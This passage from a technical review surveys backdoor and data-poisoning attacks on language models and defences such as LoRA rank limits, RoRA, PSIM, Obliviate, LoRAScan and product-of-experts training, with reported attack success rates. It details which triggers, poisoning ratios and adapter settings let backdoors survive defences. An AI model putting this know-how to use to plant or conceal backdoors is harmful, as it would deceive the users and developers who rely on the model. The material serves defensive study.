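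The protection from low rank alone evidently did not carry over to a harder task. In a later paper, *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 to write answers to factual questions. The attacker's trigger made the model add a malicious link after a normal answer. The undefended models were rank-4 LoRA adapters, and on Llama 2 their attack success rate was above 80% in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack.

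On the two datasets that give only a question, MuScleLoRA reduced the attack success rate to 1.52% or less, but clean accuracy fell by more than 20 points. When the trigger was inserted words, clean accuracy on FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 63.45% to 39.85%. Llama 2 scored 54.80% on FreebaseQA before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with the defence made it less accurate.

On the two datasets that include a passage to read, MuScleLoRA left the ASR between about 72% and 86% in five of six cases. Clean examples could not have taught the model to add the link, so some of the original gradient presumably still affected training in these runs. Training on one of the datasets also took 849 minutes instead of 252. CUBE removed the backdoor completely in all 12 cases and kept higher clean accuracy than MuScleLoRA in 11 of them.

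### A theoretical case for low rank

Liang and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA makes a model easier or harder to attack. Their theory relies on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the model's output on another:

K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

Here ∇F(x) lists how the output for x changes with each trainable weight. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays constant during training, so we can analyse it as it is at the start.

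Suppose one layer receives the vector h for the first input and h′ for the second. In full fine-tuning, that layer's weights contribute h · h′ to the kernel. LoRA starts with B at zero, so at first only changes to B can affect the output, and B receives Ah instead of h. The contribution becomes (Ah) · (Ah′), which differs from full fine-tuning by

hᵀ(AᵀA − I)h′

A starts with random entries of variance σ². If the layer's input has n numbers and the rank r is much smaller, AᵀA has r eigenvalues of about nσ², and the rest are zero. Common LoRA software sets σ² to 1/(3n). For the larger BERT model, with n = 1,024 and a rank of 8, LoRA therefore shrinks 8 directions to about a third and drops the other 1,016. No eigenvalue of AᵀA − I is positive. (The theorem as printed gives the eigenvalues of AᵀA as those of the difference, but the proof has them the right way round.)

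The main theorem is that LoRA has no more "information bits" and no more Rényi entropy than full fine-tuning if r ≤ n and σ² ≤ 1/n. Both quantities summarise the eigenvalues of the Fisher information, which describes how strongly the training loss responds to changes in the weights. Liang and colleagues take lower values to mean that training takes place on a smoother, simpler surface.

The paper then applies this result informally to the two attacks. A backdoor attacker wants the triggered and clean examples to push the weights in nearly independent directions, so that the model can learn the trigger without disturbing its real task. LoRA leaves fewer directions for this. Someone who flips labels at random wants the opposite, because wrong labels do the most damage when they push the weights along the directions the real task uses. An oversimplified model should therefore be more resistant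 to backdoors but more vulnerable to wrong labels.

### How well does the theory hold up?

The theorem doesn't fully support this argument, because LoRA's kernel is smaller for clean examples as well as poisoned ones. The result alone can't explain why LoRA would resist one kind of attack and not the other. Averaged over random starting values, AᵀA is rσ² times the identity matrix, so LoRA's part of the kernel is on average a scaled-down copy of the full one, and a higher learning rate could make up for that. Any special protection against triggers would have to come from the particular directions that A drops.

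There is also a problem with the entropy part. The paper defines it as

H_α = log(Σ λ^α) / (1 − α)

for any α of at least 0. Smaller eigenvalues do give a smaller H_α when α is below 1. When α is above 1, the denominator is negative and the inequality reverses.

Real networks are not infinitely wide either, and their kernels change as A and B change. The researchers point to this to explain why one of their predictions failed. Their theory implies that a smaller starting variance should make LoRA more vulnerable to flipped labels and less vulnerable to backdoors. When they varied the scale of the variance from 0.001 to 2, the backdoor results moved in the predicted direction, but the damage from flipped labels barely changed.

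### Experiments on six tasks

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Liang and colleagues trained the larger BERT model on six two-class tasks, including SST-2, judging grammar and detecting duplicate questions. They compared full fine-tuning with rank-8 LoRA and ran each experiment five times. The trigger was a short string of symbols at the end of the text.

The scores here are accuracies on triggered inputs, not attack success rates. If half the test examples already belong to the target class, a perfect backdoor lowers this accuracy to about 50%. LoRA scored up to 30% higher than full fine-tuning on some tasks, including SST-2 and duplicate questions, but the two were about equal on grammar judgements. Both kinds of model performed consistently on inputs without the trigger, so their owners would not have noticed the backdoor.

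Results were more mixed for four further attacks. Against a style trigger, accuracy was 85.51% with LoRA and 75.34% with full fine-tuning. The published precision and recall imply ASRs of roughly 27% and 49%. LoRA also had higher accuracy under an attack with several trigger words (89.14% versus 82.91%). An attack that left all labels correct had little effect on either model. A trigger in the instruction defeated both, with accuracies of 53.13% for LoRA and 51.37% for full fine-tuning, which correspond to ASRs of about 96% and 99%.

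The researchers also tested a generative model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They poisoned 2% of its instruction data so that a trigger would make it answer requests it should refuse.

| Attack | ASR, full fine-tuning | ASR, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.91% | 84.85% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.93% | 88.89% |
| VPI | 86.87% | 84.85% |

LoRA did better in all three comparisons, but all six figures are whole multiples of 1/99. If the test had 99 requests, LoRA's advantage was six, four and two requests. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and a defence that leaves the ASR at 85% has failed in any case. There is also no figure for an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how many of the requests the model would have answered without the poisoning.

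### The trade-off with wrong labels

As the rank rose from 4 to 512, LoRA became more vulnerable to the backdoor but less vulnerable to randomly flipped labels. With flipped labels, accuracy on SST-2 dropped markedly at ranks below about 16. Performance on clean data was stable across the range. If backdoors are the main concern, Liang and colleagues recommend the lowest rank that still performs well.

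Most developers probably encounter wrong labels more often than deliberate attacks, so this trade-off would matter even to those who are never attacked. It is also unexpected, since a model with little capacity ought to be worse at memorising random errors. This may be because a flexible model can fit a wrong label without changing its answers on similar examples, while a restricted one has to compromise between fitting that label and getting similar examples right.

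The learning rate is another possible explanation. The researchers used 3 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA at low ranks but 3 × 10⁻⁶ for LoRA at high ranks and for full fine-tuning. They tuned these rates so that each method trained well, which is reasonable because LoRA usually needs a higher rate, but it means the learning rate changed along with the rank. A rate ten times higher could make a model fit wrong labels sooner. If the researchers switched rates near rank 16, that change could even have produced the threshold on SST-2.

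*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tests the backdoor half of the trade-off more cleanly, because it used the same learning rate at every rank. Lelle trained LoRA adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a language model's instructions. The training data contained 546 clean examples and 25 poisoned ones. The attack success rate was 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, so rank itself does seem to affect how well the backdoor is learned, at least in this range.

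### Why the two verdicts on LoRA differ

Liang and colleagues compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues' figures are consistent with that comparison. The two groups disagree about whether the improvement is large enough to count as a defence.

The attacks also differed greatly in strength. Wu and colleagues poisoned 692 sentences on SST-2 and trained for ten epochs, so the model processed poisoned sentences 6,920 times. Liang and colleagues poisoned only 0.15% of the data in some experiments and trained for at most 10,000 steps of eight examples. That is little more than one pass through their version of SST-2, which has about 67,000 training examples. With 0.15% of the data poisoned, the model would process poisoned examples about 120 times. LoRA is much less likely to learn the trigger under those conditions.

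### Conditions that predict failure

The type of trigger matters most in these results. With the same LoRA adapter on AG News, ASR was 3.28% for inserted words and 98.16% for syntactic rewrites. A small adapter is more likely to learn triggers that change the whole text or insert a sentence, but length alone doesn't make a trigger easy to learn. When Lelle replaced a short phrase containing a rare term with a phrase twice as long made of common words, the average ASR fell from 100% to 79.4%.

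Adding poisoned examples also makes failure more likely, and the ASR can rise abruptly. At rank 16, Lelle measured an average ASR of 31.1% with 15 poisoned examples, 72.8% with 20 and 93.9% with 24. The nine extra examples raised the poisoning ratio only from 2.7% to 4.2%. A defender who tested an adapter at the lower ratio could badly underestimate the ASR at the higher one.

Larger models tend to need fewer poisoned examples. With 15 of them, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 96.1%, about three times that of the smaller version. Wu and colleagues' results varied by trigger. Under plain LoRA, the style trigger's ASR rose from 57.24% on the smaller BERT model to 93.86% on Llama 2, even though Llama 2 had a smaller adapter and fewer epochs. The ASR for inserted words fell from 65.57% to 16.56%. A larger model therefore seems to be a warning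 sign mainly for triggers that are already hard to keep out.

Finally, a defender who doesn't know the attack has little information for choosing the rank. In Lelle's experiment, clean accuracy was 96.3% at rank 8, 95.7% at rank 16 and 95.4% at rank 32, so the ordinary test results did not distinguish an adapter whose backdoor worked half the time from one whose backdoor always worked. Choosing a very low rank doesn't solve the problem either, since the rank-4 adapters on Llama 2 learned to add the malicious link almost every time.

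## Does an adapter help when the backdoor is already in the pretrained model?

An adapter usually makes things worse when the backdoor is already in the pretrained model. Limiting how much a model can change makes a trigger harder to learn, but in weight poisoning the downloaded model has already learned it. The model has to change to forget the trigger, so the same limit helps the attacker.

### How clean training removes a backdoor, or fails to

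The earlier classifier has the score w₁s + w₂c, where s stands for the wording (+1 or −1) and c for the presence of "cf". If an attacker publishes it with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, a negative review containing "cf" scores −1 + 3 = 2, so the classifier labels it positive.

The new owner's reviews never contain "cf", so training on them leaves w₂ at 3. It can only raise w₁, and the backdoor stops working once w₁ passes 3. That may never happen if the training method limits how far w₁ can move, or if the classifier already fits the clean reviews so well that little error is left to push w₁ up.

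Zhao, Gan and colleagues found both problems in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They used IMDB film reviews to plant backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and Meta's original LLaMA, then trained each model on clean SST-2 sentences. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence and a syntactic rewrite. In all nine combinations of model and trigger, LoRA left a higher ASR than full fine-tuning. With the sentence trigger, LLaMA's ASR was 14.19% after full fine-tuning and 100% after LoRA.

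Full fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor either. When the attacker planted the same backdoor using SST-2 itself, the model had little new to learn from the owner's data, and LLaMA's ASR after full fine-tuning was 99.67%.

LoRA also preserves harmless knowledge. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) tested how well models kept their existing abilities after further training on code. The fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 and a rank-256 LoRA model scored 0.617. On mathematics the two were almost equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, although it can forget more at large learning rates.

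### How large does the update have to be?

Luong and Chen argue in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that this is caused by the size and direction of LoRA's update, not its low rank. They analyse a linear classifier, which multiplies the input by a matrix to get one score per class. LoRA adds sΔW to the poisoned matrix, where ΔW = BA and the scale s is the alpha setting divided by the rank. The clean input and its triggered version both have length 1.

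Write σ_pre and σ_Δ for the largest singular values of the poisoned matrix and of ΔW. A matrix's largest singular value is the most that it can stretch an input of length 1. The analysis then needs three numbers between 0 and 1:

- ρ_bd is how strongly the poisoned matrix favours the target label over the correct one on the triggered input, as a share of the most that σ_pre allows.
- ρ_cl is how strongly ΔW favours the correct label on the clean input, as a share of the most that σ_Δ allows.
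- ρ_tr is the most that adding the trigger can change ΔW's effect, on the same scale as ρ_cl.

On the triggered input, the poisoned matrix pushes towards the target label with strength ρ_bd × σ_pre. The update pushes back with a strength of at least s × (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ_Δ. If ρ_eff stands for ρ_cl − ρ_tr and is positive, the correct label wins whenever s is greater than

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

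So the owner needs a larger scale if the backdoor is strong, the update is small, or the trigger interferes with the update.

Suppose ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_eff is 0.25 and the poisoned matrix's largest singular value is 20 times the update's. Then s* = 2 × 20 = 40. A common LoRA setting, with an alpha of 16 and a rank of 8, gives a scale of 2, which is a twentieth of the scale that would guarantee success.

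The proof has a gap because it assumes a minimum on the poisoned matrix's push towards the target label, but the argument needs a maximum. The result holds if ρ_bd is the exact strength of that push. Someone who knows only a minimum would have to set ρ_bd to its largest possible value, 1, which doubles the threshold in the example to 80.

The threshold is also a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, so a backdoor might fail well below it. A deep network has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, and an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ρ_bd or ρ_tr. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why LoRA fails than for choosing a setting.

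The experiments support the part about size. In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular value of LoRA's update was far below that of the pretrained weights in every layer. Luong and Chen also took a trained LoRA update for LLaMA and multiplied it by larger and larger factors. The ASR stayed near its maximum at first, then dropped sharply. Multiplying a matrix doesn't change its rank, so low rank can't explain why the backdoor survived. At a scale of 128, however, clean accuracy fell too.

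Rank may still matter indirectly, since an adapter with more trainable weights can change the model more overall. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* found that rank controls how much a model forgets. Zhao and colleagues compared two versions of P-tuning, a relative of prefix-tuning, on RoBERTa. The average ASR was 90.43% for the version with fewer trainable weights and 58.83% for the one with more.

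Luong and Chen suggest that the updates are weak partly because the poisoned model can already do most of the task. One poisoned BERT model classified 86% of a new set of reviews correctly before any further training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the rare-word trigger still had an ASR of 100% on LLaMA after LoRA raised the model's SST-2 accuracy from 51.13%, about the level of guessing, to 95.94%.

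### RoRA: a stronger update in better directions

Luong and Chen propose Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA), which changes LoRA in three ways:

1. During training, RoRA randomly drops a tenth of the pretrained weights at each step. The update then has to learn part of the real task itself, which should raise ρ_cl.
2. A penalty discourages the update from using the same directions as the pretrained weights. The trigger rule is somewhere in those weights, so this should lower ρ_tr. The penalty is ‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖², where U and V contain the directions.
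3. After training, RoRA multiplies the update by σ_pre / σ_Δ in the top three layers, which makes its largest singular value equal to that of the pretrained weights.

The penalty only makes sense for the pretrained matrix's strongest directions. The matrix usually has full rank, so penalizing all its directions would just shrink the update.

Rescaling is not enough by itself. With s = σ_pre / σ_Δ, the condition s > s* reduces to ρ_eff > ρ_bd. In the example above, the scale would rise from 2 to 20, which is half the threshold. The other two changes have to improve the update's direction enough to meet that condition.

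The table shows results on SST-2 after training on clean data. Every model had an ASR above 95% beforehand.

| Model and trigger | ASR, full fine-tuning | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RoRA | Clean accuracy, full | Clean accuracy, LoRA | Clean accuracy, RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 77.63% | 99.70% | 7.48% | 93.06% | 92.00% | 92.46% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.24% | 100% | 10.45% | 92.46% | 92.49% | 91.65% |
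| RoBERTa, word | 13.75% | 99.74% | 6.49% | 95.42% | 95.71% | 95.99% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.35% | 87.09% | 17.05% | 95.60% | 95.68% | 95.83% |
| LLaMA, word | 33.66% | 100% | 2.31% | 92.20% | 95.94% | 93.74% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.19% | 100% | 11.88% | 94.01% | 96.10% | 94.29% |

RoRA removed most of the backdoor in all six cases and had a lower ASR than full fine-tuning in five. It did less well on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. The sentence trigger still had an ASR of 60.06% on BERT and 74.90% on RoBERTa there, compared with 98% or more on both after full fine-tuning. Luong and Chen did not test syntactic or style triggers.

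The RoRA figures are the best of several runs, while those for LoRA and full fine-tuning come from Zhao and colleagues' paper. Picking the best run can't explain a fall from 100% to 2%, but it could explain some of the smaller differences from full fine-tuning. In practice, an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which run was best.

The same goes for the dropout rate. On LLaMA, the word trigger's ASR was 54.13% when RoRA dropped 5% of the pretrained weights and 2.31% when it dropped 10%. At 30%, the ASR rose sharply again and clean accuracy fell to 88.63%. Dropout also seems to lower the ASR more than the penalty does. Used alone on LLaMA, dropout cut the word trigger's ASR from 100% to 22.99%, while the penalty alone cut it only to 77.45%.

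### PSIM: using the surviving backdoor as an alarm

Zhao and colleagues detect triggered inputs by using the fact that training an adapter leaves the backdoor in place. Their detector, the Poisoned Sample Identification Module (PSIM), is a second copy of the downloaded model. The owner gives the clean training examples random labels and trains the copy on them with P-tuning. Because the labels are random, the copy's confidence on ordinary reviews stays near 50% in a two-class task. The link between the trigger and the target label survives, so the copy still classifies triggered reviews with very high confidence. PSIM rejects any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds 70%, and the main model classifies the rest.

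The table gives the ASR on SST-2 when PSIM screened inputs for a LoRA model, and the clean accuracy lost to false alarms.

| Trigger | BERT, ASR | BERT, points lost | RoBERTa, ASR | RoBERTa, points lost | LLaMA, ASR | LLaMA, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 7.92% | 1.98 | 0% | 0.05 | 0% | 1.16 |
| Sentence | 17.82% | 6.15 | 0.14% | 0.06 | 0% | 1.59 |
| Syntactic | 33.03% | 5.44 | 7.40% | 0.66 | 29.04% | 1.54 |

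Most of these results are excellent, but syntactic triggers are again the hardest to defend against. When the attacker planted the syntactic backdoor using SST-2 itself, PSIM only reduced LLaMA's ASR from 98.57% to 55.34%.

The adapter may not be essential to PSIM. A BERT detector trained by full fine-tuning gave a lower ASR for the word trigger (3.63%) than the P-tuning version, but its clean accuracy was about 1.4 points lower. Training on random labels evidently leaves the trigger rule in place even when every weight can change. PSIM refuses to classify triggered reviews but doesn't repair the model, and the owner has to run a second model on every input.

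### Obliviate: larger adapter weights and flatter attention

PSIM depends on a link between the trigger and a particular label. Some attackers don't know what task the owner will train, so they make the trigger produce an abnormal internal representation instead, which tends to cause errors in any task. Kim, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Obliviate*, designed a defence against these task-agnostic backdoors. It adds two terms to the training loss:

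L = L_task − λ₁ × (total size of the adapter's weight matrices) + λ₂ × (total size of the attention scores)

The first new term rewards large adapter weights, so that the adapter has more influence relative to the poisoned model. Luong and Chen later make a similar point about the size of the update.

The second concerns attention scores, which determine how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the sentence. Kim and colleagues observed that triggers get unusually high scores. The scores sum to 1, so the square root of the sum of their squares is smallest when they are evenly spread. It is 0.5 for four words that score 0.25 each, and about 0.97 if one word scores 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Penalising this value during clean training discourages the model from relying heavily on any one word, which should also weaken a trigger the owner has never seen.

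The owner chooses the largest λ₁ and λ₂ that reduce accuracy on clean validation data by at most 2%. This rule requires no knowledge of the attack, unlike methods whose settings depend on the trigger.

Kim and colleagues tested LoRA, prefix-tuning and the original adapter design. The table gives their LoRA results for RoBERTa on SST-2. The first three rows are task-agnostic attacks with six trigger words. These attacks count as successful if any of the six words makes the model misclassify a review that an unpoisoned model gets right.

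| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, PSIM | ASR, Obliviate | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, Obliviate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 100% | 56.22% | 9.04% | 93.30% | 91.16% |
| NeuBA | 100% | 99.77% | 8.99% | 94.29% | 92.20% |
| BadPre | 50.87% | 52.48% | 5.09% | 94.56% | 91.65% |
| Word, fixed label | 100% | – | 2.76% | 94.01% | 91.76% |
| Syntactic, fixed label | 94.19% | – | 34.00% | 92.81% | 89.62% |
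| Style, fixed label | 100% | – | 22.37% | 94.29% | 91.10% |

Obliviate works well against trigger words and moderately well against rewrites. How much the attention penalty helps against a style trigger depends on the type of adapter. On its own, the penalty cut the style ASR from 100% to 31.58% with the original adapter design and to 20.50% with prefix-tuning, but left it at 99.12% with LoRA. Rewarding large weights, on its own, cut the style ASR with LoRA to 26.32%.

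Obliviate also remained effective when the attacker anticipated it. Kim and colleagues modified the POR attack to enlarge the poisoned weights and flatten the trigger's attention scores, and the attack's ASR against the defended LoRA model was 10.62%. However, these changes weakened the attack, which had an ASR of only 66.33% without a defence.

Accuracy on SST-2 fell by two to three points with LoRA. An unpoisoned model lost 1.31 points, from 94.61% to 93.30%. The reward for large weights has no limit, so the loss never converges and the owner has to stop after a fixed number of epochs. Training for too long makes the model worse at its real task.

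### When the adapter itself is poisoned

Limiting one's own training does not protect against a backdoor in a downloaded adapter, even if the base model is trustworthy. Methods published in 2026 are therefore designed to inspect the adapter, block triggered inputs or repair the model's behaviour.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) inspects the adapter without running it. It summarises one layer's updates in 20 numbers, such as how much the largest singular value dominates. Using these numbers, a simple classifier correctly labelled all 100 test adapters as clean or poisoned for each of three base models. However, the poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones, and the attacker did not try to evade detection.

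*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) screens each prompt instead. LoRA's matrix A reduces the input to a few numbers, and LoRAScan monitors them in the 5% of places where they vary least on 40 clean prompts. A trigger tends to produce a large spike at a few words, so LoRAScan rejects prompts with unusually strong spikes. Across 75 poisoned adapters, it rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts and let through 96.59% of clean ones. Obliviate had almost no effect on the same adapters, which is unsurprising because it is designed for poison in the base model.

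*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair a backdoored model while it runs. The attacks it covers make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The method compares how the base model and the adapted model represent harmful and harmless requests, then adds a correction to the last eight layers to restore the base model's tendency to refuse. On Llama 3 8B, this reduced the average ASR from 76.77% to 38.97% and lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by two points. On Mistral 7B, the ASR after repair was 50.11%. The repair was less effective when the attacker trained the adapter to preserve the base model's refusal pattern, which raised the ASR after repair for a word trigger on Llama 3 8B from 21.21% to 60.61%.

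The two groups disagree about whether further training on clean data removes the backdoor from an adapter. Obidov and colleagues found that it cut the average rate of malicious outputs from 97.36% to 9.09%, but also changed the models' normal behaviour. Huo and colleagues trained on 300 clean mathematics problems and saw no improvement on Llama 3 8B, which still had an average ASR of 78.38%. Their adapters had already learned that kind of problem, so the further training may have taught them too little to overwrite the backdoor.

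A low ASR after a repair may also be temporary. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) retrained repaired adapters on five poisoned examples. After one epoch, the ASR was back above 90% for most of the existing repairs tested, including LoRA-Patch. An unpoisoned model also reached 100% after two epochs, so the repairs failed mainly in that the adapters still learned the backdoor faster than an unpoisoned model would. This matters to an owner who plans to train the repaired adapter further on data from untrusted sources.

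## Can a deliberately weak model absorb the trigger for a stronger one?

A weak companion model can keep a backdoor out of the main model, often with a smaller drop in accuracy than restricted training. The defender trains the two together so that learning what the weak model has already learned does little to reduce the main model's training loss, then discards the weak model. On text, this works well against triggers that are inserted words or sentences. Against syntactic and style triggers, some experiments have had excellent results and others have failed almost completely.

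### A method from research on dataset bias

Researchers first used weak companion models against shortcuts that enter datasets by accident. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) studied MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictory pairs often contain a negation, so a model can guess "contradiction" from a word such as "not".

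A very small BERT with 4 million weights, compared with 110 million in the main model, classified 67% of the sentence pairs correctly. Its most confident mistakes usually came from shortcuts. Among 1,000 such mistakes, 46% were wrong guesses of "contradiction", and nearly all of those pairs contained a negation. Training the main model to make up for the small model's mistakes raised the main model's accuracy from 26.74% to 56.41% on test pairs for which a different shortcut, word overlap, gives the wrong answer.

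A backdoor is a harder case in one respect, because the training data contains hardly any counterexamples to it. "Not" sometimes appears in pairs that are not contradictions, and those examples teach the main model not to rely on the shortcut. The trigger "cf" comes with the label "positive" almost every time, so the main model has to avoid learning the rule in the first place.

### How the weak model reduces the error signal

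Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, adapted the method to backdoors and called the result Denoised Product of Experts (DPoE). Their trigger-only model consists of the first few layers of the same kind of Transformer as the main model. During training, both models read each example, and DPoE multiplies their predictions for each class:

p ∝ p_main × (p_trigger)^β

The results are rescaled to add up to 1, and β sets the weight of the trigger-only model. Training compares the combined prediction p with the given label and adjusts both models. Only the main model is used at test time.

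For the given label, the error signal that reaches the main model's output is 1 − p. Suppose a negative review contains "cf" and carries the label "positive". The main model is undecided and gives "positive" a probability of 0.5, so without a companion its error signal would be 0.5. If the trigger-only model gives "positive" 0.99, then at β = 1 the combined probability is

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

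The error signal falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The table shows what happens with other reviews when the main model still gives both labels equal probability.

| Training example | Trigger-only model's probability for the label | Main model's error signal |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned review, trigger recognised | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Clean review that the weak model can't judge | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clean review that the weak model gets wrong | 0.10 | 0.90 |
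| Clean review that the weak model gets right | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The main model therefore learns mostly from reviews that are difficult for the weak model. The last row shows a possible drawback, because the main model also learns less from easy clean reviews.

### The trigger can end up in either model

At β = 1, the formula treats the two models identically. If the main model learns "cf" first and gives the label a probability of 0.99, the trigger-only model's error signal drops to 0.01, and it learns little about the trigger. The method therefore depends on the trigger-only model learning the trigger first. Liu and colleagues expect this because earlier work, including Anti-Backdoor Learning, found that networks learn triggers quickly, but experiments disagree on whether they do.

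The two models could also both learn the rule. If each gives the poisoned label a probability of 0.91, the combined probability is again 0.99 and training on that example nearly stops. The main model would still predict "positive" after the defender removed the weak model.

Raising β gives the weak model more influence. At β = 2, a weak model that assigns the label a probability of 0.91 reduces an undecided main model's error signal to 0.01. At β = 1, it would have to assign 0.99 to have the same effect. But a higher β also increases the weak model's influence on clean reviews. In Liu and colleagues' tests on offensive tweets, results varied only slightly within a reasonable range of β.

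### Wrong labels and unknown triggers

A poisoned review usually has the wrong label as well as a trigger, and some of its error signal still reaches the main model. DPoE therefore adds a method for learning from unreliable labels. Liu and colleagues tried four:

- R-Drop runs each example through the main model twice, with different parts randomly switched off, and penalises differences between the two predictions.
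- Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the given label with a slightly lower one.
- Symmetric cross-entropy adds a penalty that treats the model's own prediction as the correct answer.
- Reweighting gives less weight to examples that the trigger-only model classifies with high confidence.

None was best everywhere, but they usually helped. When several triggers were mixed on SST-2, R-Drop cut the ASR from 28.35% to 12.65%.

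The defender also has to choose β, the number of layers and other settings without knowing the trigger. DPoE uses part of the training data as a substitute for a poisoned test set. After training, it selects examples whose given labels get very high confidence from the trigger-only model but low probability from the main model, for instance below 0.2. A good defence should have low accuracy on these suspicious examples, measured against their given labels, and high accuracy on a set selected in the opposite way.

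This check may be partly circular. With two classes, a model that gives a label a probability below 0.2 must predict the other class. If the same trained model selects the suspect examples and is then tested on them, its accuracy on them is zero whatever the settings. The comparison is informative only if the suspect examples come from a different training run.

Graf, Liu and Chen (2024) describe a related problem in *Two Heads are Better than One*. If the weak model catches one trigger and misses another, the suspects contain only the first, and the defence looks better than it is. Graf, Liu and Chen also measure the suspects as a share of the training data, because an unusually low share suggests that the defence missed something. The defender doesn't know the true share, so they can only compare settings.

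### DPoE's results

Liu and colleagues tested BERT on SST-2, AG News and OffensEval, which contains more than 14,000 tweets labelled as offensive or not. They poisoned 5% of the data when the triggers were inserted words or an inserted sentence, and 20% when they were syntactic rewrites or a mixture of all three types. The table gives results for DPoE with R-Drop, alongside the ASR of a model trained on clean data.

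| Dataset and trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, clean model | ASR, DPoE | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, DPoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words | 97.81% | 11.18% | 6.14% | 90.94% | 91.16% |
| SST-2, sentence | 99.78% | 21.93% | 12.61% | 91.32% | 91.49% |
| SST-2, syntactic | 95.83% | 25.22% | 23.03% | 89.73% | 88.85% |
| SST-2, mixture | 96.84% | 20.61% | 12.65% | 89.62% | 89.73% |
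| OffensEval, words | 99.84% | 7.11% | 7.59% | 83.24% | 84.87% |
| OffensEval, sentence | 100% | 6.14% | 6.14% | 83.35% | 84.17% |
| OffensEval, syntactic | 98.55% | 5.33% | 5.01% | 82.31% | 84.98% |
| OffensEval, mixture | 98.86% | 4.90% | 5.88% | 81.02% | 83.70% |
| AG News, words | 99.95% | 0.70% | 0.91% | 94.47% | 94.87% |
| AG News, sentence | 100% | 0.67% | 0.82% | 94.42% | 92.51% |
| AG News, syntactic | 99.84% | 5.23% | 11.30% | 94.50% | 92.47% |
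| AG News, mixture | 99.89% | 2.05% | 10.07% | 94.13% | 90.75% |

On SST-2 and OffensEval, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to the clean model's or below it, so DPoE seems to have removed the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. Some of the syntactic backdoor probably survived on AG News. An ASR below the clean model's isn't necessarily better, because a model that had learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target label would also have a low ASR. Testing triggered inputs that truly belong to the target class would show whether the model had learned this.

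Llama 2 gave similar results on SST-2. The attack success rate was 7.32% for word triggers, 15.26% for a sentence trigger and 19.54% for syntactic rewrites, and clean accuracy fell by about one to two points.

### Several weak models for several triggers

An attacker can plant more than one kind of trigger, and a single shallow model may not learn them all. Graf and colleagues' Nested Product of Experts (NPoE) replaces the single trigger-only model with four. For each example, a small network called a gate assigns the four models weights that sum to 1. NPoE adds up the weighted logarithms of their predictions and combines the total with the main model's prediction as before.

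The main model's error signal depends heavily on how the weak models are weighted. Suppose one weak model recognises the trigger and assigns the label a probability of 0.99, while the other three assign it 0.5. With equal weights, a main model that also assigns 0.5 still receives an error signal of 0.24. If the gate gives the first weak model a weight of 0.9, the signal falls to about 0.016.

The defender plants practice triggers in a small clean dataset and trains each weak model to recognise one type. These triggers need not match the attacker's, but the defender has to guess which types to plant.

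Graf and colleagues also reran DPoE for comparison. The table includes TREC, which has just under 6,000 questions in six categories. The last column shows results for NPoE without the practice triggers. The trigger mixture contains words, a sentence, syntactic rewrites and a style.

| Dataset and trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, clean model | ASR, DPoE | ASR, NPoE | ASR, NPoE without practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
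| SST-2, syntactic | 95.6% | 27.2% | 90.6% | 40.0% | 12.9% |
| SST-2, style | 86.4% | 17.4% | 85.1% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| SST-2, mixture | 90.0% | 16.8% | 53.7% | 44.7% | 69.0% |
| OffensEval, style | 84.1% | 0.8% | 82.7% | 0.6% | 48.5% |
| OffensEval, mixture | 90.8% | 1.0% | 51.1% | 43.6% | 34.9% |
| TREC, syntactic | 100% | 3.9% | 87.2% | 4.2% | 99.8% |
| TREC, style | 59.6% | 2.0% | 58.1% | 28.8% | 57.9% |
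| TREC, mixture | 86.2% | 6.4% | 85.2% | 10.8% | 70.2% |

NPoE beat DPoE in all eight cases but left much of the backdoor in place in several of them. Its clean accuracy stayed within three points of the clean model's. The clustering method CUBE did better than NPoE against the mixture on OffensEval, with an ASR of 9.6%.

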